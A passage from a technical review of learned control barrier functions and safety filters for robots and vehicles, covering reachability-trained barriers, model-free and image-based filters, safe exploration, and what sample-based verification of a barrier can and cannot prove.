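h(x) = distance to the nearest obstacle − correction(x)

and give the network an output that is never negative. For the braking car, the correction would be v²/(2a). Whatever errors the network makes, the predicted safe region cannot overlap an obstacle on the map. This guarantees the first barrier condition and leaves the second to training.

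A grid solver produced the training targets. It computed safety values for 20,000 warehouse maps in 1.2 hours for a wheeled robot that moves at constant speed, and for 16,000 maps in 16 hours for a quadcopter with four state variables. On the real wheeled robot, the filter completed all ten runs, while three planners that optimise a short trajectory at each step completed two, four and seven. Ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 75%. A simpler version without the distance formula also completed all ten, so the experiment supports training on reachability values but doesn't show whether the correction term helps. At times h fell slightly below zero, and a small buffer around the obstacles prevented contact.

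ORN-CBF assumes that obstacles stand still and that none appears so close that the robot is already outside the new safe region. *CN-CBF* (Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig, 2026) extends the approach to pedestrians. It describes one robot and one pedestrian in relative coordinates and treats the pedestrian as an opponent who steers towards a collision, within limits on how fast people turn. This gives a single reachability problem with four state variables. Solving it takes about 10 seconds and training the network takes another 5.5 minutes, compared with 20 hours and 15 hours for an earlier method that handled several pedestrians jointly. The network has 4,837 parameters and replaces a table of 1.28 million values.

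In operation, the filter evaluates this network once for each pedestrian and combines the results h₁, …, h_M with a smooth version of the minimum:

h = −(1/β) ln( e^(−βh₁) + … + e^(−βh_M) )

The result is always below the true minimum. With the paper's setting of β = 4, the gap is ln(15)/4, or about 0.7 m, when fifteen pedestrians have equal values, so the filter becomes more cautious in a crowd.

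They tested the filter in 100 random scenarios at each crowd size, with up to 15 pedestrians for a ground robot and up to 20 for a quadrotor. The pedestrians did not try to avoid the robot. CN-CBF had the highest success rate at every crowd size, up to 18% above the strongest alternative, without taking longer paths. In a flight test with five other drones as moving obstacles, CN-CBF avoided a collision, but two hand-designed barriers did not.

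Its success rate still fell as the crowds grew denser. Derajić and colleagues attribute this mainly to the difference between the combined barrier and the true value for all pedestrians at once. A robot may be able to avoid either of two people approaching from opposite sides but have no action that avoids both. Each pairwise value is then positive, and their exact or smooth minimum can be positive too. Derajić and colleagues also state that excluding obstacles from the safe region does not certify the barrier condition.

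Both methods depend on a grid solver for their targets. In his dissertation, Derajić replaces the solver with a tree search. The action that raises V fastest lies at a corner of the allowed set, as in the training loss that uses the best action, so the search tries only sequences of corner actions and records the best worst-case margin it finds. He trains on these margins, with a penalty like that of the reachability barrier networks, and obtains candidates for systems with 13 state variables.

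## Learning a barrier when the dynamics are unknown or the input is an image

Most of the methods so far need f and g, the functions that describe how the machine moves. Nobody can write these functions down accurately for a robot arm that lifts a soft bag or a legged robot whose feet strike the ground. The third penalty in the training loss and the constraint that the CBF-QP enforces at every control step both contain ḣ = ∇h·(f + gu), which is impossible to compute without f and g.

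When the dynamics are unknown, a log of transitions (a state, an action and the next state) still provides an estimate of ḣ for each recorded action. The estimate is the change in h between the two states, divided by the time between them. The filter also needs ḣ for actions that nobody has tried in the current state, which is harder to estimate.

*Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems by Learning Discriminating Hyperplanes* (Lavanakul, Choi and colleagues, 2024) writes the filter's constraint as a(x)·u ≥ b(x), where a = L_g h and b = −L_f h − α(h). The filter depends on the dynamics only through a and b. For the car at 12 m and 10 m/s, with α(h) = h, these are 2 and 8. For a machine with m actuators, a and b together contain m + 1 numbers in each state, however many state variables the machine has. A designer can compute these numbers from a learned model of the dynamics, train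 a network to output them, or replace the constraint with a learned function that scores actions directly.

### How model errors compound

The most familiar approach is to learn a model first. One network learns f and g from the log, and the rest of the method stays the same. But the model's error then affects both the barrier's training and the filter at run time. V-OCBF, for example, was least safe when it used a learned model for both.

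Suppose the model predicts that full braking gives 5 m/s², but the real car brakes 10% less than predicted at every pedal position, so it reaches only 4.5. A barrier trained on the model is h = d − v²/10. At 10 m/s, this barrier counts the car as safe from 10 m away from the wall, although the real car needs 11.1 m to stop. The filter uses the same model, so it also overestimates the braking. At 12 m it requests 4 m/s² and gets 3.6, so h falls at 2.8 m/s instead of the permitted 2. Full braking from 12 m would still stop the car, but if the driver never brakes harder than the filter requires, the car hits the wall at a little over 1 m/s.

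### State-action barriers

He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, avoid the model by giving the barrier a second input, the action. Their function Q(x, u) comes with a safe set S that contains no failure states, and it has to meet two further conditions (with positive meaning safe):

1. In every state of S, some allowed action has Q(x, u) ≥ 0.
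2. From any state of S, every allowed action with Q(x, u) ≥ 0 leads to another state of S.

The filter picks the action with Q ≥ 0 that is closest to the nominal action. It does not need to predict the next state, because Q is trained to account for the consequences of each action.

For a system that moves in discrete steps, an ordinary barrier h directly gives such a function, Q(x, u) = min(ℓ(x), h(x′)), where x′ is the next state. The resulting filter accepts any action that keeps the next state inside the region, so it intervenes late. If the car is travelling at 10 m/s and its controller acts ten times per second, the filter requires no braking until the wall is 11 m away. The required braking then rises from zero to 5 m/s² as the distance falls to 10 m. The CBF-QP with α(h) = h starts to require braking at 20 m.

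When no barrier is available, He and colleagues train Q in one of two ways. The first learns from an expert controller by fitting an ordinary barrier h alongside Q, so that Q(x, u) ≥ βh(x) for the expert's action, with β between 0 and 1, and h(x′) ≥ Q(x, u) for every sampled action. Under these conditions, the filter never lets the system leave the set {h ≥ 0}. The second uses reinforcement learning with the undiscounted Bellman equation for the safety value. That equation has several solutions, but they prove that any solution with a non-empty safe set is a valid state-action barrier. They add a loss term that raises Q because the largest solution has the largest safe set.

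They compared the reinforcement-learning version with a filter built on a learned model, using a simulated vehicle with four state variables that moved among four round obstacles. All 141 starting states lay inside the regions that both filters had learned, so a valid barrier with correct dynamics would have kept every run safe. The table gives the share of safe runs.

| Nominal controller | No filter | Learned model and barrier | State-action barrier |
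|---|---|---|---|
| Steers for the goal, ignores obstacles | 58.2% | 79.4% | 100% |
| Steers for the goal, repelled by obstacles | 81.6% | 80.9% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning, no safety penalty | 70.9% | 79.4% | 96.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with a safety penalty | 82.3% | 89.4% | 100% |

He and colleagues attribute the rival method's failures to errors in its dynamics model as well as in its barrier. The model had a mean squared error of 0.00024. If that is in the vehicle's own units, the typical error per step is about 0.015, or roughly 30% of the 0.05 the vehicle moves per step at full speed. However, they trained the state-action barrier on constraints tightened by 0.2 and describe no such margin for the rival method, so the margin may explain some of the gap.

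They also prove how much error in a learned Q can be tolerated, but only for the other training methods. In the expert version, suppose the two inequalities fail by at most ε. The filter must then accept actions down to Q = −ε(1 + β)/(1 − β), and the designer must tighten the constraints by 2ε/(1 − β). Without the lower threshold, an error could make every action look unsafe and leave the filter with no solution. The tighter constraints compensate for the lower threshold. With β = 0.1 and the ε of 0.083 that they found on the training samples, the required tightening is 0.18. With β = 0.9 it would be 1.66, and no permitted state would remain, since one constraint keeps the speed between 0 and 1.

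The theorem does not bound the error of the reinforcement-learning version, because that version sets β to 1 and the undiscounted update is not a contraction. The results in the table come from this version, so they have no guarantee. The expert version inherits the expert's failures. From one starting point, the expert got stuck inside an obstacle, so the trained barrier classed that state as unsafe and the filter could not help. The reinforcement-learning version steered around the obstacle from the same point.

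Learning a function of state and action also takes more data than learning a function of state alone. He et al. used a million random state-action samples for a vehicle with four state variables and two inputs.

### Discriminating hyperplanes

Lavanakul and colleagues use a linear constraint without a barrier function. Their network takes the state and outputs a and b, which define a hyperplane a·u = b in the space of actions u. The filter accepts actions on one side of the hyperplane and rejects those on the other.

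Their supervised version needs only a yes-or-no test of whether a state belongs to a known control-invariant set. For each sampled state, they hold each of several random actions constant for a short lookahead time and check whether the system is still in the set. The network then learns the hyperplane that best separates the safe actions from the unsafe ones, with a higher penalty for accepting an unsafe action than for rejecting a safe one.

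The lookahead time does the work that α does in the barrier condition. For the car at 12 m and 10 m/s, with the exact safe set, these are the actions that would count as safe:

| Lookahead | Least braking labelled safe |
|---|---|
| 0.1 s | −4.8 m/s² (almost full throttle) |
| 0.5 s | 2.8 m/s² |
| 1 s | 3.8 m/s² |

A longer lookahead makes the filter act earlier. If the lookahead is too long, there may be no constant action that passes the test, even though the system could stay safe by changing its action along the way.

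This approach works even where a value function is flat and so has no gradient for the filter to use. In a jet-engine model, Lavanakul and colleagues took the safe set from a discounted reachability value that is zero throughout the set. The learned hyperplanes kept the engine in the set and closely matched hyperplanes computed separately for each state.

When no invariant set is known, Lavanakul and colleagues use reinforcement learning. The agent outputs the hyperplane itself and earns a reward for each step without a failure. On a cart that balances a pole, the same filter served three tasks without retraining. The supervised filter allowed no violations. The reinforcement-learning filter allowed some, but far fewer than PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method that learns the task and a penalty for violations together. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 16 state variables and six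 inputs, there were about as many violations as with PPO-Lagrangian, although the task reward stayed close to that of an agent without constraints. They report that the task policy visited states unlike those on which the hyperplanes were trained.

A reward for survival also gives little information about how close the system came to failing. The system can survive just as long under a filter that rejects nearly everything as under a permissive one, and a bonus in the reward only partly counteracts this.

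### Deep QP Safety Filter

In *Deep QP Safety Filter*, Kim and Kim (2026) return to the safety value and learn the missing derivative terms from transitions. The system must be control-affine, but the designer need not know f or g. The designer also doesn't need a formula for the failure margin ℓ, as long as a sensor measures its value at each step.

They train two networks. One outputs the safety value V(x). The other supplies its rate of change V̇(x, u), which is linear in the action, so the filter can read a and b from it. Each loss pulls one network's output towards a target computed from a transition of length δt. With the discounting left out, the targets are

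V(x) ← min( ℓ(x), V(x′) ) − δt · q(x, u)

V̇(x, u) ← [ min( ℓ(x′), V(x′) + δt · max over u′ of V̇(x′, u′) ) − V(x) ] / δt

The first target contains a correction q(x, u), the rate at which the recorded action loses value compared with the best action. q is never positive, and is zero for the best action. Without discounting, q is the smaller of ℓ(x) − V(x) and V̇(x, u). The second target is essentially the change in V between the two states, divided by the time between them.

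In the car example, the true value at 12 m and 10 m/s is 2. A driver who coasts for 0.1 s reaches 11 m, where the value is 1. The second target is therefore (1 − 2)/0.1 = −10, which is the correct rate for coasting, and q is also −10. The first target is 1 + 0.1 · 10 = 2. Without the correction it would be 1, and a log of mostly careless driving would make the learned value of a safe state too low. V-OCBF addresses the same problem by giving more weight to the best recorded outcomes.

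Kim and Kim claim that, in the exact setting, the learned value and its derivatives converge to the correct solution, even if that solution has kinks. They prove only that, with discounting, the update for V is a contraction if q stays fixed, and the update for V̇ is a contraction if V stays fixed. In training, both networks change together and each changes the other's target, so these two results alone do not establish that the pair converges. Even if it converged perfectly, the result would be the discounted value, which places the edge of the safe set too close to the failure.

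On a double integrator, the learned value approached the analytic solution, including its jumps, for several step lengths. Kim and Kim then ran the filter while a reinforcement-learning agent learned its task, on a double inverted pendulum and on Hopper, a one-legged robot. The tasks rewarded risky behaviour, such as moving the base of the pendulum far from the centre. The filtered agent reached higher rewards sooner than plain reinforcement learning, PPO-Lagrangian and the hyperplane filter, and it had far fewer failures, though it still had some. A variant that used the same value as a switch did worse on these unstable systems. Hopper is a useful test because its state jumps when the foot lands, which violates the theory's smoothness assumption. All these results are from simulation.

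The methods above do not prove that a trained filter is valid. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) adds a verification stage. After pre-training, it searches for counterexamples to a set of sufficient conditions for validity and retrains the filter on them until none remain, then checks the result with a tighter bound. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the filter as a network whose layers reproduce the steps of a quadratic-program solver, because that structure is easier to verify than an ordinary network.

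### Images and latent states

A camera image has tens of thousands of numbers but still leaves out important information, such as how fast an object is moving. In a world model, an encoder compresses recent observations into a shorter list of numbers, the latent state z, and a second network predicts how z changes after each action. In earlier work, Nakamura and others learned a safety value on z. Their filter switched between the nominal policy and a fallback, which prevented failures but often stopped the robot from doing its task.

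In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) find two reasons why such a value makes a poor barrier and propose a fix called LatentCBF.

People can easily label an image as "spilled" or "not spilled", but they can't easily say how close a robot is to spilling. The failure margin is therefore usually a classifier, which jumps from a high value to a low one at the edge of the failure set. For the car, suppose the margin is +1 in front of the wall and −1 behind it. The safety value is then +1 in every state from which the car can stop. At 12 m from the wall and 10 m/s, gentle and hard braking both keep the value at +1, so it doesn't distinguish between them until gentle braking would leave the car unable to stop in time.

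To support this, Nakamura and colleagues prove an upper bound on the steepness of the discounted safety value. If L_ℓ is the Lipschitz constant of the margin, L_f that of the dynamics and γ the discount factor, then the value's Lipschitz constant is at most

L_ℓ · max( 1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f) )

provided that γL_f < 1. The condition is demanding. With their γ of 0.995, L_f must stay below about 1.005. Even a simple car with 20 steps per second exceeds that, because a difference in speed becomes a difference in position. The theorem also shows only that a smooth margin is enough for a smooth value, not that it is necessary. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions may fail in latent spaces, and use the result as a motivation.

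The other cause is that reinforcement learning usually trains the critic on the safety policy's actions. A safety policy that never grasps the bag produces no data about dragging it across the table, but the filter has to evaluate such actions when the nominal policy proposes them.

To correct the margin, the method adds two terms to the classifier's loss. The first raises the margin on safe states and lowers it on failed ones. The second is a gradient penalty that pulls the slope of the margin towards a small constant at points between safe and failed latent states. This penalty comes from a method for training image generators. The labels stay binary. To correct the critic, the method takes about half of the training trajectories from the nominal policy and half from the safety policy. On the nominal trajectories, the critic's target also uses the nominal policy's next action, so the critic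 estimates what happens if the nominal policy continues. This estimate can be more pessimistic than the true safety value.

The resulting filter looks for the action closest to the nominal one that satisfies

Q(z, u) − ε ≥ ρ · ( Q(z, u_safe) − ε )

where u_safe is the fallback's action, ε is a small buffer and ρ is between 0 and 1. A higher ρ makes the filter stricter. Since Q is not linear in the action, the filter draws thousands of candidate actions and keeps those that pass. It can score 7,600 of them in about 10 ms. Predicting each next latent state with the world model took 115 ms for 30 candidates, and with 50 the graphics card ran out of memory.

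In simulation, a car moving at a fixed speed had to avoid two round obstacles, using an overhead image and its own heading. The gradient penalty cut the largest one-step change in the margin by 86% without reducing its accuracy. Without a filter, 41% of runs were safe. The table shows how far each filter changed the steering when it intervened.

| Margin and filter | Average change to the action | Safe runs |
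|---|---|---|
| Classifier, switch | 1.5 | 97% |
| Classifier, barrier | 1.3 | 97% |
| Smooth, switch | 2.0 | 100% |
| Smooth, barrier (LatentCBF) | 1.1 | 100% |

Nakamura and colleagues report a 45% reduction with LatentCBF, but their baseline is the most intrusive filter in the table, a switch that uses the same smooth margin. Compared with the older classifier-based switch, the reduction is about 27%.

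The hardware test gives stronger evidence. A robot arm guided by two cameras had to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. Its nominal policy was trained on both good and bad grasps. Each filter ran 20 times from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switch, smooth margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, classifier margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
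| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

With the switch or the classifier-based barrier, runs that would have spilled stalled instead, while with LatentCBF most of them ended in successful lifts. LatentCBF succeeded in all 20 runs from the position where the nominal policy always spilled. From the position where the policy's grasp was sometimes good and sometimes bad, it succeeded in 40% of runs and stalled in the rest, partly because the filter pushed the arm into states outside the nominal policy's training data. Sixty runs without a spill are compatible with a true spill rate of up to about 5%.

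A separate test isolated the effect of the mixed training data. The robot followed a fixed, unsafe lifting motion ten times per filter. LatentCBF removed the upward part of the motion and let the bag slide along the table. When the same filter was trained without the nominal policy's actions, the robot moved erratically and spilled in 20% of runs.

### Learning the barrier while exploring

Spilling sweets does little harm, so the robot could collect all the failures its classifier needed. For a machine that breaks when it fails, collecting this data is a circular problem, because the data that best locate the edge of the safe set come from states near or beyond it, and the machine can visit those states safely only if it already has a good barrier.

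Methods that learn safety from observed violations need some violations to learn from. Even on a simple inverted pendulum, the ones compared by Luo and Ma (2021) needed at least 80 unsafe runs. Their paper, *Learning Barrier Certificates*, aims to avoid unsafe runs entirely. Its two main assumptions are that the initial policy is safe, even if it achieves almost nothing, and that the dynamics model is calibrated, meaning that it predicts a set of possible next states that always contains the true one.

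Their algorithm, CRABS, repeats four steps:

1. Explore with a noisy version of the current policy. Try an action only if every next state that the model considers possible has h ≥ 0. If none of the sampled actions passes, use the current policy, which the barrier certifies.
2. Retrain the dynamics model on the new data.
3. Train a barrier that certifies the current policy under the new model.
4. Improve the policy's reward while keeping it certified.

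The barrier's form makes it positive at the starting state and negative on the failure set for any network parameters, so training only has to make the region invariant. Like the adversarial method of Liu and colleagues, training searches for the worst states in the region, but it adds random noise to the gradient steps because plain gradient ascent from many starting points tends to end at the same state.

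For the car, suppose the initial policy never brakes harder than 2 m/s². A calibrated model might predict that full braking gives anything from 2 to 8 m/s². The barrier has to use the lower bound, so at 10 m/s its safe region starts 25 m from the wall. Braking slightly harder far from the wall provides data that narrows the range, and the safe region grows without a crash. If the model instead extrapolates confidently to 8 m/s² when the tyres can deliver only 5, the barrier puts the edge of the safe region at 6.25 m, and a car that starts braking there hits the wall because it needs 10 m to stop.

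In simulation, Luo and Ma's method had no safety violations on tasks where earlier methods had hundreds before earning a decent reward. One task was to swing a rod as far as possible without reaching 90 degrees, so the agent had to work close to the limit. But the tasks had only two to four state variables, and Luo and Ma say they do not aim for a formal guarantee. Neural networks' predictions aren't guaranteed to be calibrated where they have no data, and the search for the worst states can miss some.

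More recent methods drop these assumptions but allow some failures. Kim and Kim's method requires neither a safe initial policy nor a calibrated model, and its filter reduces failures during learning without eliminating them. He and colleagues acknowledge that collecting data for their barrier will violate the constraints. They suggest using a simulator, but the result then depends again on how well the simulator matches the machine. LatentCBF trains its critic inside the world model, in imagined runs of at most eight steps because longer predictions become unreliable. Training the critic this way adds no risk to the robot, but the world model and the failure labels still come from real runs, some of which ended in a spill.

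## What a check on sampled states proves

Suppose a trained candidate barrier shows no violations when tested on 10,000 fresh states. Papers use the word "verified" for two different claims that can follow from such a test. The stronger claim is that the barrier conditions hold at every state in the region, which makes the candidate a valid barrier. This claim requires an upper limit on how fast the conditions can change between samples. The weaker claim is that the conditions hold at most states, say 99.9% of them. It requires only independent random samples, but it does not establish invariance.

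Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, describe certificates such as barriers as a way to replace a condition on whole trajectories with one on single states. This relies on Nagumo's theorem, whose condition must hold at every state on the edge of the region. A barrier that satisfies the condition at 99.9% of the edge isn't enough, because the system can leave through the rest. They also warn that the word "certificate" does not imply that anyone can check one efficiently.

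### From the samples to the states between them

For the stronger claim, Robey and colleagues use an ε-net, a finite set of samples such that every state of the region lies within distance ε of one of them. Write q(x) for ∇h·(f + gu) + α(h), which has to be non-negative for the barrier condition to hold. Keep the action u fixed at the one the demonstrator took at the nearest sample x_i. Suppose that q is at least m at every sample and changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then, for any state x in the region,

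q(x) ≥ q(x_i) − L‖x − x_i‖ ≥ m − Lε

If L ≤ m/ε, the right side is non-negative and the condition also holds at x. One recorded action can be used for all the states around a sample because the definition requires only that some allowed action satisfy the condition at each state.

The signs of h follow in the same way. Suppose every state in the unsafe layer lies within ε of a sample where h is at most −m_u. If the slope of h stays below m_u/ε, then h is negative throughout the layer. Similarly, if h is at least m_s at the safe samples and its slope is at most m_s/ε, then h is non-negative within ε of each one. The margins m_u and m_s come from the hinge loss, and here they allow for how much h can change between samples.

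Robey and colleagues define their region as the union of balls of radius ε around the demonstrated states, so the samples automatically form an ε-net of it. The proof therefore covers only the neighbourhood of the data. If two demonstrations run more than 2ε apart, it does not cover a strip between them.

Requiring a positive margin also shrinks the safe region. With the exact barrier for the car, h = d − v²/10, full braking holds h constant. On the edge of the region, even the best action therefore satisfies the barrier condition with zero margin, so no spacing is fine enough for this proof. If the designer plans for braking of 4 m/s² while the brakes can deliver 5, the barrier becomes d − v²/8. At 10 m/s, full braking now raises h by 2.5 per second, which leaves a margin, but the region at that speed starts 12.5 m from the wall instead of 10 m.

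### The planar example in numbers

Robey and colleagues worked through every condition for one system, the planar test with the ring of demonstrations. Each of its two coordinates follows ẋ = −x + (x² + 1)u, and α(h) = h. In this test, h was a weighted sum of 200 cosine waves with random frequencies (random Fourier features), not a neural network.

| Condition | Margin | Spacing ε | Steepest slope allowed |
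|---|---|---|---|
| h negative in the unsafe layer | 0.3 | 0.0333 | 9 |
| h non-negative around the inner samples | 0.1 | 0.0167 | 6 |
| Barrier condition | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.6 |

The limits on the slope of h are easy to meet. Between the outermost circle of safe samples, at radius 0.333, and the unsafe circle, at radius 0.5, h has to fall from 0.1 to −0.3. That takes an average slope of 2.4, well below the limits of 6 and 9.

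The barrier condition is harder. Its left side contains the gradient of h, so its slope depends on how sharply h curves. On a ring, h has to rise from the inner edge and fall again towards the outer one, so its gradient reverses within a few tenths of a unit. This makes a slope limit of 0.6 hard to meet. The paper's check is more lenient than the table suggests, because it compares the slope at each sample with the actual value of q there. If q is 0.1 instead of the required 0.01, the slope can be as high as 6. The samples passed this check.

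The theorem requires the steepest slope anywhere within ε of a sample, but Robey and colleagues computed the slope only at the sample itself. The two are close when the function is smooth and ε is small, but the slope may be steeper elsewhere within ε, so the check does not prove that the theorem's condition holds.

### Finding the Lipschitz constant of a network

The whole argument depends on L, which is hard to compute for a neural network. Multiplying the norms of the weight matrices gives an upper bound on the slope of h for the usual activation functions, but the bound is very loose. A network with three weight matrices of norm 3 gets a bound of 27, even if its actual slope is much smaller. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard. By 2020, semidefinite programming could give a tighter bound, but only for the slope of h. The barrier condition needs the slope of the gradient of h, and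 the only general method Robey and colleagues knew for estimating it was to sample the trained network and look for the largest value.

Sampling the slope brings back the original problem, because the largest sampled slope may be lower than the true maximum. *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (2021) uses a more careful method, which measures slopes between many pairs of sampled states, fits an extreme-value distribution to them and takes the end point of that distribution as the Lipschitz constant. This is a reasonable estimate, but any claim about every state that depends on it is statistical.

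The constant L and the margins also depend on each other, because the designer needs L to choose the margins, and the margins affect the trained function, which determines L. Robey and colleagues therefore iterate. They train, compute the constants, check the conditions, adjust the margins and train again.

In *Learning a Formally Verified Control Barrier Function in Stochastic Environment*, Tayal, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead limit the network's slopes and its first and second derivatives during training, so no separate check is needed afterwards. Newer methods, such as the one in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, replace the single Lipschitz constant with bounds computed over whole regions. The Lipschitz argument for the barrier condition fails for ReLU networks because their gradient jumps at the kinks, where random samples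 almost never land.

The 2022 survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* adds that a Lipschitz proof is conservative even with a good constant, because it assumes the worst possible change between every pair of neighbouring samples.

### The number of samples grows exponentially

The ring in the planar example is just under one unit across, so a spacing of 0.0167 corresponds to about 60 points along each axis. The table shows what the same density requires for systems with more state variables.

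| State variables | Samples at 60 per axis |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3,600 |
| 3 | 216,000 |
| 6 | 47 billion |
| 12 | 2 × 10²¹ |

A computer that checks a billion states per second would finish the six-variable case in under a minute. The twelve-variable case, the size of a quadrotor model, would take about 69,000 years. These counts are underestimates, because the centre of a grid cell moves farther from the corners as variables are added. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Mulagaleti and Del Prete, 2025) gives the grid spacing that guarantees an ε-net in n dimensions as 2ε/√n, which raises the six-variable count from 47 billion to about 160 billion.

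Demonstrations help, as Robey and colleagues note, because they restrict the region to states that matter for the task. This restriction reduces the base without changing the exponent.

Mulagaleti and Del Prete save samples in another way. They work in discrete time, where x′ is the next state and the barrier condition reads h(x′) ≥ (1 − a)h(x) for some a between 0 and 1. To prove only that the system stays inside the region, it is enough that h(x′) ≥ 0. A state deep inside has far more slack for this than a state near the edge. If every sample satisfies the original condition with a margin δ, the spacing in a layer of the region can be as large as

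ε = ( δ + (1 − a) h ) / ( L_h L_f )

where h is its lowest value in the layer, L_h is the Lipschitz constant of the barrier and L_f that of the system under its controller. With the numbers from their example (δ = 0.01, a = 0.2, L_h = 1.69 and L_f = 1.43), the spacing is 0.004 at the edge and 0.34 at the deepest point.

They tested the idea on a system with two state variables and a small tanh network, and also required h to fall no faster than a set fraction per step. A uniform net would have needed between 2.1 and 2.8 million samples, depending on that fraction. Varying the spacing by layer reduced this to between 0.11 and 0.27 million, which is still a lot for two variables. The check took 6 to 15 seconds. They also estimated L_f from sampled pairs of states, which gives a lower bound, but the theorem requires an upper bound.

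### Errors in the model and in the state estimate

So far the proof assumes exact f and g and a perfectly measured state. Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, drop both assumptions. They suppose that the designer has models f̂ and ĝ whose errors are at most Δ_F and Δ_G, and an estimator that turns a measurement y, such as a camera image, into a state within Δ_X of the true one. A robust output control barrier function has to satisfy, at the estimated state and for some allowed action,

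∇h·(f̂ + ĝu) + α(h) − ‖∇h‖(Δ_F + Δ_G‖u‖) − C Δ_X ≥ 0

The first subtracted term is the most that a model error could lower ḣ. The second accounts for error in the state estimate, and C bounds how fast the rest of the expression changes with the state.

For the car whose brakes deliver 10% less than the model predicts, Δ_G = 0.1. If the car measures its state exactly, the robust condition at 12 m and 10 m/s is −10 + 2u + 2 − 0.224u ≥ 0, because the gradient of h there is (1, −2), with a norm of 2.24. The condition requires a braking command of 4.5 m/s², of which the brakes deliver 4.05, slightly more than the 4 that the car needs. At the edge of the region, it would require 5.6 m/s², more than the brakes can provide. The function d − v²/10 is therefore not a valid robust barrier for this car, and training has to find a smaller region.

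The net now has to cover the space of measurements. Lindemann and colleagues prove that if the estimated states in the demonstrations have spacing ε, the corresponding measurements form a net with spacing L_Y(ε + Δ_X). Here Δ_X is the largest estimation error and L_Y is the Lipschitz constant of the map from states to measurements. More demonstrations shrink ε but not Δ_X, so beyond some density only a better estimator helps.

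This version is still meant to cover every state, but it relies on strong assumptions. Each measurement has to determine the state uniquely, so a single image is not enough when the state includes speed. The error bounds must also hold everywhere in the region. If a designer estimates them from test data, the guarantee depends on how accurate those estimates are.

### What 10,000 samples without a violation prove

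Random samples support the weaker claim without a Lipschitz constant. Let p be the probability that a randomly sampled state violates a barrier condition. The probability that N independent samples contain no violations is (1 − p)^N. For N = 10,000 and p = 0.07%, this is about one in a thousand. A test with no violations in 10,000 samples therefore shows, with 99.9% confidence, that p is at most about 0.07%.

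This calculation does not depend on the number of state variables, which makes the method attractive for large systems. But with more variables, violating states that make up the same share of the region can form a much wider set. Suppose the region is a ball and all the violating states form a smaller ball inside it. If the smaller ball fills 0.07% of the region, its radius is 2.6% of the region's radius in two dimensions, 30% in six and 55% in twelve.

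This geometry also connects the two kinds of claim. Mulagaleti and Del Prete use the violating share to bound the radius of the largest ball that could fit among the violating states. If that radius is small enough, every violating state is close enough to one that passes with a margin for the Lipschitz argument to apply. Reducing the bound to 1/60 of the region's radius with 99.9% confidence takes about 25,000 samples in two dimensions and 320 billion in six, because the number of samples needed again grows exponentially with dimension.

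*Data-driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (2021) takes the same step by tightening the sampled constraints. For a violating share p in n dimensions, the extra margin is the Lipschitz constant times p^(1/n). With p = 0.07% and n = 6, the margin is 0.3 times the Lipschitz constant. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains that a Lipschitz constant can remove the violating share from the guarantee, but the guarantee still holds only with a certain confidence because the samples were random.

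### From a share of states to a run

A filter has to work at every step of a run. If it acts 20 times per second, a 50-second run has 1,000 steps. Suppose the state at each step follows the distribution used in the test. The chance of a violation at any one step is then at most 0.069%. By the union bound, which adds up the chances for all steps, the chance of at least one violation in the run is at most 69%, however the steps depend on one another. If they were independent, the chance could still reach 50%.

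Lowering the bound to 1% would require about 690,000 samples without a violation, or about 50 million for a one-hour run.

In practice, the union bound does not apply, because it assumes that the visited states follow the test distribution, and the filter often holds the system near the edge of the region. If a band along the edge makes up 1% of the region and contains all the violations, then violations that cover 0.069% of the region cover 6.9% of the band, where the system may spend most of its time.

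Whether a violation leads to a crash depends partly on where it occurs. Deep inside the region, h can briefly fall faster than the condition permits without reaching zero. At the edge, a violation may mean that no allowed action keeps the system inside, and reaching a single such state is enough for the system to leave the region.

Under random disturbances, a system that is likely to stay safe for one step may still be unlikely to stay safe for long. A system that leaves the safe set with probability 0.069% at each step, independently, has only about a one in a thousand chance of still being inside after 10,000 steps. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) therefore derives separate guarantees for the next step and for the next k steps. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct" and describes guarantees with both an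 error rate and a confidence level.) *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) proves that the probability of staying safe forever is positive for some starting state exactly when the safe set contains a non-empty robust invariant set, one that the system does not leave under the disturbances. A small error rate per step does not remove the need for such a set.

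To bound how often runs fail, a designer can sample runs instead of states. If 10,000 simulated runs from random starting states all stay safe, then with 99.9% confidence at most 0.07% of starting states lead to a failure. This bound covers the whole run, so it doesn't need to be multiplied by the number of steps. But it holds only for the tested duration, simulator and nominal policy, whereas a valid barrier protects the system under any nominal policy.

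### Scenario bounds and conformal prediction

A count of violations does not show their severity, which can be measured by a score s(x), the largest amount by which state x violates any barrier condition. If N states are drawn independently, the probability that more than a share ε of all states have a score above the largest one in the sample is at most (1 − ε)^N.

This is the simplest case of the scenario approach, which replaces a constraint at infinitely many states with the same constraint at N random ones, solves the resulting optimisation problem, and bounds the share of unseen states where the solution fails. Here the only unknown is a single number, the margin that covers all the samples. The standard bounds also allow more unknowns if there are more samples, but they require the problem to be convex. It is not convex in the weights of a network, so papers on neural barriers freeze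 the trained network and apply the bound to the margin alone.

Freezing the network matters for another reason. If the same samples also choose the barrier, the bound has to allow for every barrier that training might have chosen. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* uses a bound of this type, with

M ≥ (5/ε) ( ln(4/δ) + D ln(40/ε) )

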